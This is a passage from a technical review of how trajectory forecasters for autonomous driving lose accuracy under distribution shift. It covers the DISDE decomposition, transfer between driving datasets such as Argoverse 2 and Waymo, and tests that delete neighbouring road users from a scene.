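$$R_P(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell\mid X=x],\qquad R_Q(x)=\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell\mid X=x].$$

The forecaster is the same in both. To isolate the effect of behaviour, one has to average $R_P$ and $R_Q$ over the same mix of scenes. That mix can't include roundabouts if the old data have none, because $R_P$ is unknown there. Cai and colleagues therefore define a shared distribution $S$, which favours scenes that are common in both datasets. With $p$ and $q$ as the frequencies of scene $x$ in the old and new data, its density is

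$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)} .$$

$s$ is zero wherever $p$ or $q$ is zero. Where one is much smaller than the other, $s$ is roughly proportional to the smaller one. If the datasets have identical scenes, $s$ equals both $p$ and $q$.

Now go from the old average error to the new one in three steps. Change the mix of scenes from $P$ to $S$ while keeping the old behaviour, then switch to the new behaviour on $S$, and finally change the mix from $S$ to $Q$:

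$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]={}&\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]-\mathbb{E}_P[R_P]\big)&&\text{commoner hard scenes}\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]\big)&&\text{changed behaviour}\\&+\big(\mathbb{E}_Q[R_Q]-\mathbb{E}_S[R_Q]\big)&&\text{unseen scenes}\end{aligned}$$

The intermediate averages cancel, so the terms always add up to the whole loss.

In a hypothetical example, a forecaster trains on data with 80% straight driving and 20% turns. The new city has 40% straight driving, 30% turns and 30% roundabouts.

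| Scene | Old share $p$ | New share $q$ | $pq/(p+q)$ | Shared share $s$ | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.267 | 0.69 | 1 m | 1 m |
| Turn | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.120 | 0.31 | 2 m | 3 m |
| Roundabout | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | unknown | 5 m |

The average error rises by 1.60 m, from 1.20 m in the old data to 2.80 m in the new city. On the shared mix of scenes, it is 1.31 m with the old behaviour and 1.62 m with the new. Hard scenes being more common therefore accounts for 0.11 m of the rise, changed behaviour for 0.31 m, and unseen scenes for 1.18 m.

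### What each term recommends

If accuracy drops mainly because hard scenes are more common in the new city, the old data already contain the right examples and the developer can reweight them. Here, matching the new city's mix of straight driving and turns means giving each turn three times the weight of each straight case.

If the changed-behaviour term is large, the forecaster needs newly recorded future trajectories from the new city, or an extra input that explains why people there act differently. If the unseen-scenes term is large, the forecaster needs recordings of the missing scenes, in this case roundabouts.

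The name "unseen scenes" is slightly too narrow, since the term also covers scenes that are just rarer in the shared mix than in the new city. Without roundabouts, the new city's average error would be 1.86 m, so roundabouts account for 0.94 m of the term's 1.18 m. The other 0.24 m arises because turns make up 43% of the remaining scenes in the new city and only 31% of the shared mix. Cai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from how the loss divides between the two terms for changed scenes.

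None of the three terms separates difficulty from lack of preparation, so a reference model is needed to tell how much of each term training on such scenes could remove. The 5 m error on roundabouts may be high because the forecaster never saw one, or because drivers' exits are hard to guess. If a reference model trained on roundabouts still had an error of 4 m, adding roundabout recordings to the forecaster's training data would lower the city's average error by only 0.3 m. Similarly, the extra metre of error on turns could arise because drivers follow different habits or because they have become less predictable.

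Defining the shared mix as the smaller of $p$ and $q$ changes the terms in the example only a little, to 0.13, 0.33 and 1.13 m. Another option is to keep only scenes whose two frequencies are similar enough. If the smaller frequency must be at least 60% of the larger, only turns remain, and the terms become 0.80, 1.00 and −0.20 m. Cai and colleagues found the same sensitivity in their census experiments and advise against using a threshold.

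### Estimating the terms with a classifier

Real scenes don't come in three tidy kinds with known frequencies. Cai and colleagues avoid estimating $p$ and $q$ by training a classifier to tell old scenarios from new ones. With equal amounts of both, its ideal output is

$$\pi(x)=\frac{q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)},$$

the probability that scenario $x$ is new. This is exactly the weight, up to a constant, that turns the old data into a sample from $S$. The weight for the new data is $1-\pi(x)$. A scenario counts for more the harder it is to recognise as belonging to its own dataset.

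In the constructed example, the classifier gives $\pi$ values of 1/3 for straight driving, 0.6 for turns and 1 for roundabouts. The weighted average over the old data is

$$\mathbb{E}_S[R_P]=\frac{0.8\cdot\tfrac13\cdot 1+0.2\cdot 0.6\cdot 2}{0.8\cdot\tfrac13+0.2\cdot 0.6}=1.31\ \text{m},$$

as before. The same calculation with $1-\pi$ on the new data gives 1.62 m, with roundabouts at weight zero. If a share $\alpha$ of the pooled data is new, both weights need dividing by $(1-\alpha)\pi+\alpha(1-\pi)$. They still stay within limits, whereas the usual weight $q/p$ can become enormous for a scene that is rare in the old data.

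The estimate must use old scenarios that the forecaster didn't train on, or overfitting will look like a distribution shift. The classifier also has to score scenarios outside its training set, so Cai and colleagues split the data into parts and score each part with a classifier trained on the others. They recommend checking that the average of $\pi$ matches the true share of new data, that the predicted probabilities are calibrated and that the datasets overlap. Repeating the estimate on resampled data gives standard errors.

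### What Cai and colleagues found

Their census experiments predict whether a person has a job. The team partly built the shifts, so they knew which term should be large. In one test they removed education from the inputs, trained on West Virginia and tested on Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. Accuracy was 70% in West Virginia and 61% in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 percentage points of the drop to a change in the relation between inputs and employment, with a standard error of about 1 point, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the other two terms. Adding education to the inputs raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%.

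Another test applied a model trained only on people aged 25 or younger to the general population. The unseen-cases term was 17.2 points, and the other two were close to zero. Training on people of all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

They then trained on a sample where young people were merely overrepresented. The unseen-cases term was again the largest, at 5.2 points, compared with 2.0 for hard cases becoming more common. Yet reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%, because the sample included older people. A developer who finds a large unseen-cases term should therefore check whether the existing data lack those scenes before paying for new recordings.

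The satellite experiment explains why a remedy failed. The task was to classify land use, with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 or later. Cai and colleagues compared a conventionally trained network with DANN, a method that trains a network to produce features that look alike for old and new images. They used each network's own final features in place of $x$, and obtained these drops in accuracy, in percentage points:

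| Term | Conventional training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| Commoner hard images | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relation between features and land use | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Unseen images | 4.62 | 1.49 |

DANN made the features of old and new images more alike, but the same features then corresponded to different land uses in the two sets. The total drop fell only from 7.4 points to 7.0. A forecaster could have the same problem if its training removed every feature that distinguishes two towns whose drivers behave differently.

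### What changes for trajectory forecasting

No published work seems to have used DISDE on a trajectory forecaster, so its value there is untested. Outcomes are easier to collect in driving than for employment in Maryland, which takes a survey, because a vehicle can record where road users went within seconds of each forecast. *Forecasting the Past* avoids even that short wait by having a model predict the second half of the observed history from the first. It is harder to meet rare scenes often enough. The recorded futures also have gaps because the vehicle loses sight of some road users, and those may be the ones behind a lorry at a busy junction.

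Many samples can contain little independent evidence. At the busiest intersection studied by Ranjan and colleagues, 100,000 samples covered about six signal cycles. Standard errors for such data should come from resampling whole signal cycles or drives, because treating overlapping samples as independent would make the estimate look far too certain.

The inputs are a bigger obstacle. A classifier that receives full maps and tracks can probably recognise a city from its road layout, or a dataset from its measurement noise. It will then assign almost every scenario a probability near 0 or 1, which leaves hardly any of the shared scenes that DISDE requires to be valid. A practical solution is to replace $x$ with a shorter description $z$, as Cai and colleagues did for satellite images. This could consist of speeds, gaps and junction types, or of the forecaster's internal features. Another option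 is the 32-number scene description from *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings*, produced by a network that learned to reconstruct observed motion and predict future motion. Over 552 pairs, distances between datasets in this description correlated strongly with how well forecasters transferred, so it captures at least some of what matters for prediction.

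How scenes are described can change the diagnosis. Suppose the constructed example records only whether a path is straight or bends. Turns and roundabouts then form a single group, with an average error of 2 m in the old data and 4 m in the new city. The terms become 0.16 m for hard scenes being more common, 0.72 m for changed behaviour and 0.72 m for unseen scenes. The changed-behaviour term more than doubles although nobody drives differently, because the description no longer shows that roundabouts are new. Too little detail makes new scenes look like new behaviour, but adding too much removes the overlap. A result that holds under several sensible descriptions deserves more trust.

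The choice of error measure also affects which changes DISDE can detect. DISDE needs a measure that averages over individual cases, which rules out soft mAP but allows minFDE and Brier-FDE. Of these, minFDE can miss a behaviour shift completely. Suppose a forecaster predicts two exact paths for a car at a junction, with probability 0.9 for waiting and 0.1 for pulling out. In the old town 90% of drivers wait, and in the new town 90% pull out. One of the two paths is always exactly right, so minFDE is zero in both towns and so is the changed-behaviour term. The average Brier penalty, however, rises from 0.09 to 0.73. A score based on the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened also reveals the change.

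Results from *Shifts* are consistent with this. For one model, minADE rose by 17% (0.818 to 0.960) from familiar to shifted data, while a likelihood-based score, where lower is better, rose from 59.6 to 98.5. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and the likelihood-based score reflects errors in position as well as in probability. Still, anyone looking for a behaviour shift should run DISDE on a measure that includes the probabilities.

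### Related work and later methods

Two traffic studies address a similar question but don't measure the three terms. *Locating and Repairing Domain Shift in VLM Trajectory Planning* (2026) compares path planners on one pair of similar camera images, chosen from 200 frames each in Boston and Singapore. A planner without the study's repair method failed only on the Singapore image. The study interprets this as evidence that the failure came from the planner's internal features, not the content of the images. But one pair can't show how common the failure is, and the two images were the most similar available, not identical.

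*Incorporating Long-term Data in Training Short-term Traffic Prediction Model* (2024) predicts traffic volumes with separate modules for two kinds of shift, changed relations and changed inputs. On New York taxi data, removing the first module raised the error from 7.07 to 7.28, and removing the second raised it to 7.15. The first module helped more, but the second may have helped less because it is badly designed, not because changed inputs matter less.

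*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022), developed at the same time as Cai and colleagues' work, presents a general method for attributing a loss of accuracy to more than two parts of the data-generating process. It estimates how performance would change if only some parts changed, and gives each part its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders in which the parts could change. This could separate the effect of a change in traffic density from that of a change in weather. But Cai and colleagues point out that the method doesn't deal with scenes that occur in only one dataset, and roundabouts are such scenes.

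DISDE's terms are averages, so a higher error at junctions and a lower one on motorways can cancel out. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) addresses this by searching for subgroups on which the model's performance falls by more than a chosen amount. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) looks for the smallest set of inputs that explains a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. In forecasting, this might show that drivers' response to gaps has changed while their response to traffic lights hasn't.

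*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends Shapley attribution to models that outline regions in an image, such as lesions in a brain scan, and separates the effect of a new scanner from that of different annotators. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes a change in the population from a change in how software produces the data. A forecaster's accuracy could likewise change because of new traffic or a new tracking system, and DISDE could easily attribute the effect of one to the other.

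## How much of the loss comes from differences between datasets?

When a forecaster is tested on a new dataset, both the traffic and the way it was recorded change, so both contribute to the rise in error. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* (2024) makes this point about sensor noise, which changes along with the traffic. Datasets also differ in how much history they provide, how far ahead the forecaster must predict, which map layers they contain and which road users count towards the score.

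Each of these differences can raise the error even if everyone drives the same way. With one second of history instead of five, a forecaster may miss that a car has been slowing down for a while. Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, so an average over eight seconds is usually higher than one over six. According to Feng and colleagues, map points are about 0.5 m apart in Waymo, 1 m in nuScenes and 0.2 to 2 m in Argoverse 2, so the network receives different numbers for the same bend. When Schumann and colleagues retrained Wayformer on Argoverse 2 with other history lengths and sampling intervals, its minFDE ranged from 1.34 to 1.62 m with no change in the traffic.

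### Reducing two datasets to what they share

Researchers can remove some of these differences by homogenisation, which means reducing the datasets to a common format. In *Improving Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving via Polynomial Representations* (2024), Yao, Yan and colleagues homogenised Argoverse 2 and Waymo, then trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo. In their 2025 study, Yao and colleagues trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2.

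| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo | Common version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of recording | 11 s | 9.1 s | 9.1 s |
| History | 5 s | 1.1 s | 5 s |
| Future to predict | 6 s | 8 s | 4.1 s |
| Lane centre lines | yes | yes | yes |
| Lane boundaries | yes | not in junctions | no |
| Labels for lanes in junctions | yes | no | no |
| Road users to predict | 1 | up to 8 | 1 |
| Recording vehicle can be the target | no | yes | no |
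| Target visible throughout | yes | not always | yes |

The target is the road user whose forecast is evaluated. The team chose the first road user on Waymo's list of up to eight that stayed visible and wasn't the recording vehicle. The list has no particular order, so the choice is effectively random. The common version has 199,908 training scenarios from Argoverse 2 and 472,235 from Waymo.

Removing the map layers is unlikely to explain a large loss, because two published forecasters retrained on the reduced version of Argoverse 2 did about as well on it as they had on the full version. The datasets still differ in other ways. For example, Waymo's lane segments are longer, and each company used its own tracking software and rules for picking scenes.

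### Two ways of learning from the other road users

The team compared three forecasters. QCNet has 7.6 million parameters, Forecast-MAE has 1.9 million, and the team's own model, EP ("Everything Polynomial"), has about 345,000.

A scenario usually contains many road users besides the target, and their recorded futures can serve as extra training examples. Forecast-MAE describes the whole scene from the target's position. It predicts six paths for the target and one for each other road user, and weights errors on the target more heavily. QCNet describes the scene from each road user's own position, predicts six paths for each, and weights all errors equally. Yao and colleagues call the first approach heterogeneous augmentation and the second homogeneous augmentation. They built EP both ways, as EP-F (like Forecast-MAE) and EP-Q (like QCNet), and also trained every design on the targets alone.

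Homogeneous augmentation, which trains a forecaster on other road users in the same way as on targets, helped models trained on Argoverse 2 when they were tested on Waymo. Compared with training on targets alone, it reduced single-mode minADE, the average error of the most probable path, from 1.63 to 1.32 m for QCNet and from 1.36 to 1.14 m for EP. Forecast-MAE's error was 1.74 m with or without the other road users, so including them is not enough by itself. The benefit probably comes from learning a full six-path forecast for each one.

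### Describing paths with polynomials

Most forecasters read and write a path as a list of positions, one every tenth of a second. EP uses smooth curves instead. It summarises the five seconds of history with a polynomial of degree 5 in Bernstein form:

$$x(\tau)=\sum_{i=0}^{5}\binom{5}{i}\tau^i(1-\tau)^{5-i}\,\omega_i,\qquad 0\le\tau\le 1 .$$

Here $\tau$ runs from the start of the history to the present, and the six $\omega_i$ are control points on the ground. The curve starts at the first control point and ends at the last, and the four in between pull it towards them. This reduces the history from 50 positions (100 numbers) to six control points (12 numbers). Yao and colleagues represent lanes and crosswalks with polynomials of degree 3. Where a Waymo lane segment is too long for one such polynomial, they halve it repeatedly until the fitting error is below 0.1 m. Fitting curves to lanes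 also reduces a difference in how the datasets were recorded, because the fitted curve depends little on how densely a company sampled the lane.

In the 2024 version, EP predicts a road user's position, velocity and acceleration three and six seconds ahead. With the current position, this gives seven conditions for each coordinate, just enough to determine a polynomial of degree 6. The predicted path therefore starts where the road user is and can't zigzag from one step to the next.

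Limiting the shapes a trajectory can take may help because it removes errors that are specific to one tracking system. Suppose a tracker records a car's position ten times a second, alternately 5 cm too far forward and 5 cm too far back. If the car moves at a steady speed, its measured speed alternates between 1 m/s too high and 1 m/s too low. A network that reads raw positions can learn to rely on this pattern, which doesn't help it on data from another tracker. Fitting a polynomial of degree 5 to fifty positions removes most of the pattern.

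EP-Q was less accurate than QCNet on Argoverse 2, the dataset they were trained on, with a single-mode minADE of 1.16 m compared with 0.90 m. EP's small size alone doesn't seem to explain its better transfer, since it still lost less accuracy than versions of QCNet and Forecast-MAE shrunk to about its size. But EP also differs from both in other parts of its architecture, so isolating the effect of the polynomials would require training the same network once with lists of positions and once with polynomial curves.

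### Training on the larger dataset seemed to make transfer worse

EP-Q transferred better from Argoverse 2 to Waymo than from Waymo to Argoverse 2. Its single-mode minADE fell by 0.022 m (1.9%) going from Argoverse 2 to Waymo, but rose by 0.643 m (78%) in the other direction. Yao and colleagues had expected forecasters trained on Waymo to transfer better, because Waymo has more than twice as many scenarios.

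The table gives minFDE over six modes in metres. The last column follows from the published increases.

| Trained on → tested on | Argoverse 2 → Argoverse 2 | Argoverse 2 → Waymo | Waymo → Waymo | Waymo → Argoverse 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QCNet | 0.70 | 1.02 | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| Forecast-MAE | 0.79 | 1.54 | 0.83 | 1.37 |
| EP-F | 0.87 | 1.38 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| EP-Q | 0.92 | 1.15 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

When EP-Q and QCNet were trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, their errors were almost equal, at 1.20 and 1.21 m. EP-Q's error had risen by 49% and QCNet's by 74%, a difference that arises mainly because QCNet started from a lower error on Waymo. Yao and colleagues count the smaller rise as an advantage of EP-Q's polynomials. When the two were trained on Argoverse 2 and tested on Waymo, QCNet's error again rose more but was still lower than EP-Q's.

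The asymmetry also looks different beside a local model trained on the test dataset. On Waymo, the EP-Q from Argoverse 2 had a single-mode minADE of 1.139 m and the local EP-Q had 0.821 m. On Argoverse 2, the EP-Q from Waymo had 1.464 m and the local one 1.161 m. Each change in error then splits into lack of preparation and a difference between the two home scores:

| Direction | Change in error | Lack of preparation | Difference between home scores |
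|---|---|---|---|
| Argoverse 2 → Waymo | −0.022 m | 0.318 m | −0.340 m |
| Waymo → Argoverse 2 | +0.643 m | 0.303 m | +0.340 m |

By this comparison, EP-Q transferred about equally poorly in both directions. Its error hardly changed when it was transferred to Waymo because the common version of Waymo is easier for it, or because the local model there had more training data.

In the same comparison using minFDE over six modes, three of the four forecasters even lost less accuracy going from Waymo to Argoverse 2 than in the other direction. EP-Q trained on Argoverse 2 was 0.35 m worse on Waymo than the local model, while EP-Q trained on Waymo was 0.27 m worse on Argoverse 2. The corresponding gaps were 0.55 and 0.47 m for EP-F, and 0.71 and 0.58 m for Forecast-MAE. Only QCNet lost more coming from Waymo, with gaps of 0.32 and 0.51 m. However, QCNet had run out of memory on Waymo's larger maps,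 so the team gave it only the 50 road users and 80 map elements closest to the recording vehicle, which can leave out the road around a distant target.

These differences are too small to show which direction is worse. The forecasters trained on Argoverse 2 learned to predict six seconds ahead, while those trained on Waymo learned to predict only the 4.1 seconds scored in the test. If the longer task increased the first group's error by 4 to 7 cm, it would explain the whole advantage of training on Waymo.

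### Easier targets or cleaner tracks

Yao and colleagues offer two explanations for the asymmetry. The first is that their common version made Waymo's prediction task too easy. Both companies searched their recordings for road users that turn, brake or react to others. Waymo's original format starts the forecast after 1.1 seconds, while the common version starts it after 5 seconds. By then a car may have finished its turn, so the forecaster only has to predict it driving straight on.

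To check this, the team compared the motion of Waymo's targets with constant velocity:

$$\mathbf d=\frac{(\mathbf p_{\text{end}}-\mathbf p_{\text{start}})\,\mathbf R_{\text{start}}}{\lVert\mathbf v_{\text{start}}\rVert\cdot 4.1\ \text{s}} .$$

$\mathbf R_{\text{start}}$ rotates the displacement so that its first component points along the road user's initial heading. A car that keeps its speed and direction has $\mathbf d=(1,0)$. A car starting at 10 m/s would cover 41 m at constant speed, so if it brakes and covers only 20.5 m straight ahead, it has $\mathbf d=(0.5,0)$. The values of $\mathbf d$ were more spread out with the start at 1.1 seconds than at 5 seconds. This is good evidence that the later start made Waymo easier, but not that Waymo became easier than Argoverse 2, because the team ran the check only on Waymo.

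The second explanation is that Argoverse 2's tracks are noisier than Waymo's, as an earlier analysis by the same group found. A forecaster trained on clean tracks may treat the jitter in Argoverse 2 as real movement, while one trained on noisy tracks has learned to ignore it. Noise in the recorded futures also raises the measured error of every forecaster on Argoverse 2, including one trained on that dataset.

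The study can't separate the effects of noise and target selection because each dataset has only one noise level and one way of choosing targets. Switching datasets changes both, along with the streets and the number of training scenarios. Yao and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question open. Both explanations also account better for the lower errors on Waymo than for why training there would prepare a forecaster badly. For EP-Q, the lower errors account for nearly all of the asymmetry.

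An experiment using only Waymo data could change one factor at a time. Every forecaster would get 1.1 seconds of history and predict the next 4.1 seconds. Researchers would make two versions of the data from the same recordings and targets, one with forecasts starting 1.1 seconds into the recording and the other with forecasts starting at 5 seconds. They would train on each version twice, once with the original tracks and once with noise added to match the level in Argoverse 2. The four training sets would be the same size and come from the same streets.

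All four forecasters would take the same test on Argoverse 2. With $e_{t,\text{clean}}$ and $e_{t,\text{noisy}}$ as their errors there for starting time $t$, the two effects are

$$\begin{aligned}\text{late start}&=\tfrac12\big[(e_{5,\text{clean}}-e_{1.1,\text{clean}})+(e_{5,\text{noisy}}-e_{1.1,\text{noisy}})\big],\\ \text{clean tracks}&=\tfrac12\big[(e_{1.1,\text{clean}}-e_{1.1,\text{noisy}})+(e_{5,\text{clean}}-e_{5,\text{noisy}})\big].\end{aligned}$$

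The first number will be large if easy targets cause the loss, and the second will be large if clean tracks do. If both are small, the cause must lie elsewhere, for example in road layouts or driving habits. The added noise would have to imitate a real tracker's errors, which often persist over several readings. Each training run would also need several repeats.

### Waymo prepared forecasters better in UniTraj

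*UniTraj* found the opposite ranking a year earlier. Feng and colleagues spaced map points 0.5 m apart, dropped heights and vehicle sizes, and used two seconds of history to predict the next six. On Argoverse 2, an MTR trained on Waymo had a Brier-FDE of 3.63, 1.55 worse than an MTR trained on Argoverse 2 itself. On Waymo, the MTR trained on Argoverse 2 was 2.55 worse than the one trained on Waymo.

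Waymo's larger size doesn't explain this. With 30,000 samples from each dataset, AutoBot lost 1.14 when trained on Waymo and tested on Argoverse 2, and 1.85 in the other direction. Feng and colleagues credit Waymo's variety, including about twice as many turns as the other datasets. They also give the forecaster two seconds of history, which leaves more of those turns in the future it has to predict. The conflict with Yao and colleagues' result therefore fits the first of their explanations, though the two studies also differ in their map layers, targets and error measure.

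*UniTraj* also reports AutoBot's losses between nuPlan cities, where the format stays the same. They ranged from 0.5 to 2.5, and both of AutoBot's losses between Waymo and Argoverse 2 fall within that range. So new streets and driving habits can cause a loss of this size on their own, although the nuPlan models had fewer training samples and recording differences may still contribute.

Pedestrian forecasts lost less accuracy. AutoBot's Brier-FDE for pedestrians was 25% worse than the local model's on Waymo and 14% worse on Argoverse 2, compared with 79% and 29% for vehicles. Pedestrians' movement depends less on lanes, so differences between the maps may account for part of the vehicles' loss, though no one seems to have tested this directly.

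Merging the datasets helped most where a dataset was small. Training on all three produced a large gain on nuScenes, and on Argoverse 2 it lowered MTR's Brier-FDE from 2.08 to 1.99 and Wayformer's from 2.38 to 2.12. On Waymo, which supplied about nine tenths of the merged data, the scores barely changed. AutoBot improved only on nuScenes, and Feng and colleagues suspect that it is too small to benefit from more data. The larger models' results show that one network can handle several recording formats if it is trained on all of them.

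Training on the datasets one after the other worked less well. An AutoBot trained on Waymo and then fine-tuned (briefly retrained) on Argoverse 2 improved by 0.92 on Argoverse 2 but got worse by 0.52 on Waymo. In the reverse order, the model improved by 2.06 on Waymo but got worse by 0.98 on Argoverse 2.

A dataset that records traffic from several viewpoints could help isolate the effect of the sensors. *RetroMotion* (2025) uses *UniTraj*'s protocol to test a Waymo-trained forecaster on V2X-Seq, which has separate parts for vehicle sensors, roadside sensors and the two combined, but it averages the scores over all three. Separate scores would show whether the viewpoint matters, provided the traffic in the three parts is comparable.

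### From vehicle sensors to drones

The German roundabouts in *STEP* come from rounD, a dataset filmed by drone, so the test changes the country, the road layout and the viewpoint at once. Schumann and colleagues selected scenes in which a driver about to enter either waits for a vehicle already in the roundabout or goes first. They also fine-tuned the Argoverse 2 forecasters on roundabouts for a twentieth of the usual number of training rounds. The table shows minFDE in metres.

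| Model | Argoverse 2 only | Argoverse 2, then briefly rounD | rounD only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 6.34 | 3.59 | 3.62 |
| FJMP | 15.07 | 6.99 | 5.78 |
| AutoBot | 12.46 | 3.18 | 3.99 |
| Wayformer | 8.07 | 2.68 | 2.98 |

Brief fine-tuning removed most of the loss, and three of the four models ended up slightly or clearly better than models trained only on roundabouts. Their earlier training on American traffic evidently still helped.

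Forecasters that had not been trained on roundabouts could also predict who would go first. Schumann and colleagues measured this with the AUC, the probability that a forecaster gives a higher chance of going first to a random case where the vehicle did go first than to a random case where it waited. The models trained on Argoverse 2 scored 0.966 to 0.984, and those trained on rounD scored 0.974 to 0.990. Wayformer scored marginally higher without the roundabout training. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from predicting where the vehicles go and how fast, rather than who gives way. Who gives way may simply be easy to guess from the current speeds and distances.

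*COTTA* (Park, Lim and colleagues, 2026) tested QCNet, trained on Argoverse 2, on South Korean recordings with only two seconds of history. Its minFDE was 1.46 m without adaptation, 0.72 m after fine-tuning the whole network, and 0.44 m after fine-tuning only the decoder. The paper reports far larger gains over a model trained only on the Korean data, but that model is a doubtful baseline. Its minADE was lower than the unadapted QCNet's (0.54 against 0.77 m) but its minFDE was much higher (2.72 against 1.46 m), which suggests a problem in its training.

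*HetroD* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports results for MTR on a drone dataset from Taiwan, recorded with a single system. When trained on that dataset, MTR had a Brier-FDE of 0.44 at familiar locations, 0.42 at another time of day and 1.17 at new locations. The error was 3.30 when MTR was trained on SinD, a Chinese drone dataset, and 6.71 when it was trained on Waymo. A new location thus added 0.73 to the error, and training on another drone dataset added a further 2.13. The 0.44 may be too low, because a random split can put neighbouring moments of the same flight in both the training and test sets.

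Chen and colleagues attribute the larger loss from Waymo mainly to viewpoint, since drones record every road user while a vehicle's sensors miss some that are hidden behind others. But pedestrians and riders of two- and three-wheelers make up 70% of road users in HetroD, 62% in SinD and only 12% in Waymo. Because SinD resembles HetroD in both traffic and viewpoint, the comparison doesn't show which matters more.

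### Breadth matters more than similarity

The 24 datasets in *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* are evidence against viewpoint as the main barrier. In its scene description, several drone datasets, including inD from Germany, lie close to nuScenes, Argoverse 2 and Waymo. The study measures this closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has a direction. For a single feature with a bell-shaped distribution in the test data ($\mu_e,\sigma_e$) and the training data ($\mu_t,\sigma_t$), it is

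$$D(e\,\|\,t)=\ln\frac{\sigma_t}{\sigma_e}+\frac{\sigma_e^2+(\mu_e-\mu_t)^2}{2\sigma_t^2}-\frac12 .$$

If the means are equal, $D$ is 0.65 when the training data are three times as spread out as the test data, and 2.90 when the test data are three times as spread out as the training data. The second value is larger because narrow training data leave much of a broad test set uncovered. For the full 32-number description, the divergence is 358 for a forecaster trained on Waymo and tested on nuScenes, and 36,602 for one trained on nuScenes and tested on Waymo.

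Across the 552 pairs, the rank correlation between this divergence and the error was 0.81, where 1 means an identical ordering. Three measures that ignore direction reached only 0.41 to 0.48. Coverage therefore predicts transfer better than similarity does. *Towards Generalizable and Interpretable Motion Prediction* likewise found that accuracy fell less when transferring from Argoverse to the INTERACTION dataset than in reverse, and attributes this to Argoverse's wider range of places.

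The correlation of 0.81 uses the raw error on the test dataset, without subtracting a local model's error, so some of it may reflect how hard each dataset is. The ratio of average speeds alone gave a correlation of 0.62. The description comes from a network trained to reconstruct the recorded tracks, so it can include sensor noise as well as traffic patterns. A developer can use the divergence to choose a training dataset, and the nearer datasets were generally better starting points for fine-tuning on Argoverse. To learn whether the remaining distance comes from the traffic or the recording, the developer would have to change one while holding the other fixed.

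## Which inputs and which parts of the model cause the errors?

Moving a forecaster to a new city or dataset changes many things at once. An intervention changes only one. Researchers take a recorded scenario, alter a single input and run the same forecaster again, so any difference in the forecast must come from the alteration. With $x$ as the original input and $x'$ as the altered one, the effect on the error is

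$$\Delta=e\big(f(x'),y'\big)-e\big(f(x),y\big).$$

Here $y$ is the recorded future and $y'$ is what would have happened in the altered scene. Nobody observed $y'$, so the test works best when we can safely assume that $y' = y$. For example, shifting a measured position by 10 cm doesn't change where the car went, but bending the road would have changed its path.

Removing an irrelevant parked car from the input should not change the forecast, but removing the car in front usually should. Both tests are needed because a forecaster that ignores all other road users would pass the first.

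### Deleting neighbours

In *Causal Agents*, Roelofs, Sun and colleagues (2022) had five annotators watch each 20-second recording in Waymo's validation data and mark every road user who would influence a human driver in the recording vehicle's place. They counted a road user as relevant if any of the five marked it, so that the rest could be deleted safely. On average, 13% of the road users in a scene were relevant. Navarro and colleagues later used these labels for their background-agent split.

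The team then deleted all the relevant road users, all the background ones, or as many background ones as there were relevant ones. In a fourth test, it deleted everything stationary. The forecasters predicted only the recording vehicle's path. The table gives minADE in metres, averaged over forecasts of three, five and eight seconds. The last three columns give the average size of the change per scenario, whether accuracy improved or worsened.

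| Model | Original error | Error without background | Change: all background deleted | Change: equal number deleted | Change: relevant deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPath++ | 0.376 | 0.395 | 0.141 | 0.062 | 0.153 |
| SceneTransformer | 0.250 | 0.265 | 0.067 | 0.023 | 0.068 |
| Wayformer | 0.393 | 0.406 | 0.101 | 0.042 | 0.122 |

The average error understates the effect of removing background road users, because increases and decreases in error largely cancel out. For MultiPath++, a forecaster from 2021, removing them raised the average error by only 0.019 m, but individual errors changed by 0.141 m on average, or 37.5% of the original error. These two numbers imply that the increases added 0.080 m to the average and the decreases subtracted 0.061 m. The forecast improved in 43% of cases.

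Deleting relevant road users changed the forecasts two and a half to three times as much as deleting the same number of background ones. The forecasters therefore distinguish between the two, but a street full of irrelevant cars still affects their forecasts. Deleting relevant road users mainly tests whether the forecasts change at all, because the driver might have acted differently without them, and the recorded path may no longer be the right answer.

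Roelofs and colleagues suspect that MultiPath++ relies on other cars to locate the road, because in one scene without background traffic it predicted right turns in the middle of a straight road. They also suspect that nearly empty scenes are rare in training, in which case the test partly measures how unfamiliar an empty street is. Overfitting seems to contribute too, since a copy of MultiPath++ trained for too long was more sensitive to the deletions.

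*Super Agents and Confounders* (Jost, Paparusso and colleagues, 2026) repeated the deletions with two newer forecasters, MTR and a related model, EDA. Removing background road users changed MTR's errors by 12.7% and EDA's by 17.0%, while removing relevant ones changed them by 61.7% and 72.7%. The difference between relevant and background road users is much clearer here than in the 2022 study, though the two studies trained their models differently.

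Jost and colleagues also measured the effect of each neighbour separately. Deleting neighbours one at a time can miss their influence. Suppose two pedestrians block a car's path, and the forecaster's error is 1 m if its input includes either or both of them and 4 m if it includes neither. Removing just one pedestrian leaves the error at 1 m, so neither seems to matter. Shapley values avoid this by adding the neighbours in every possible order and averaging the effect of each. Whichever pedestrian is added first reduces the error by 3 m and the second doesn't change it, so each gets a value of −1.5 m.

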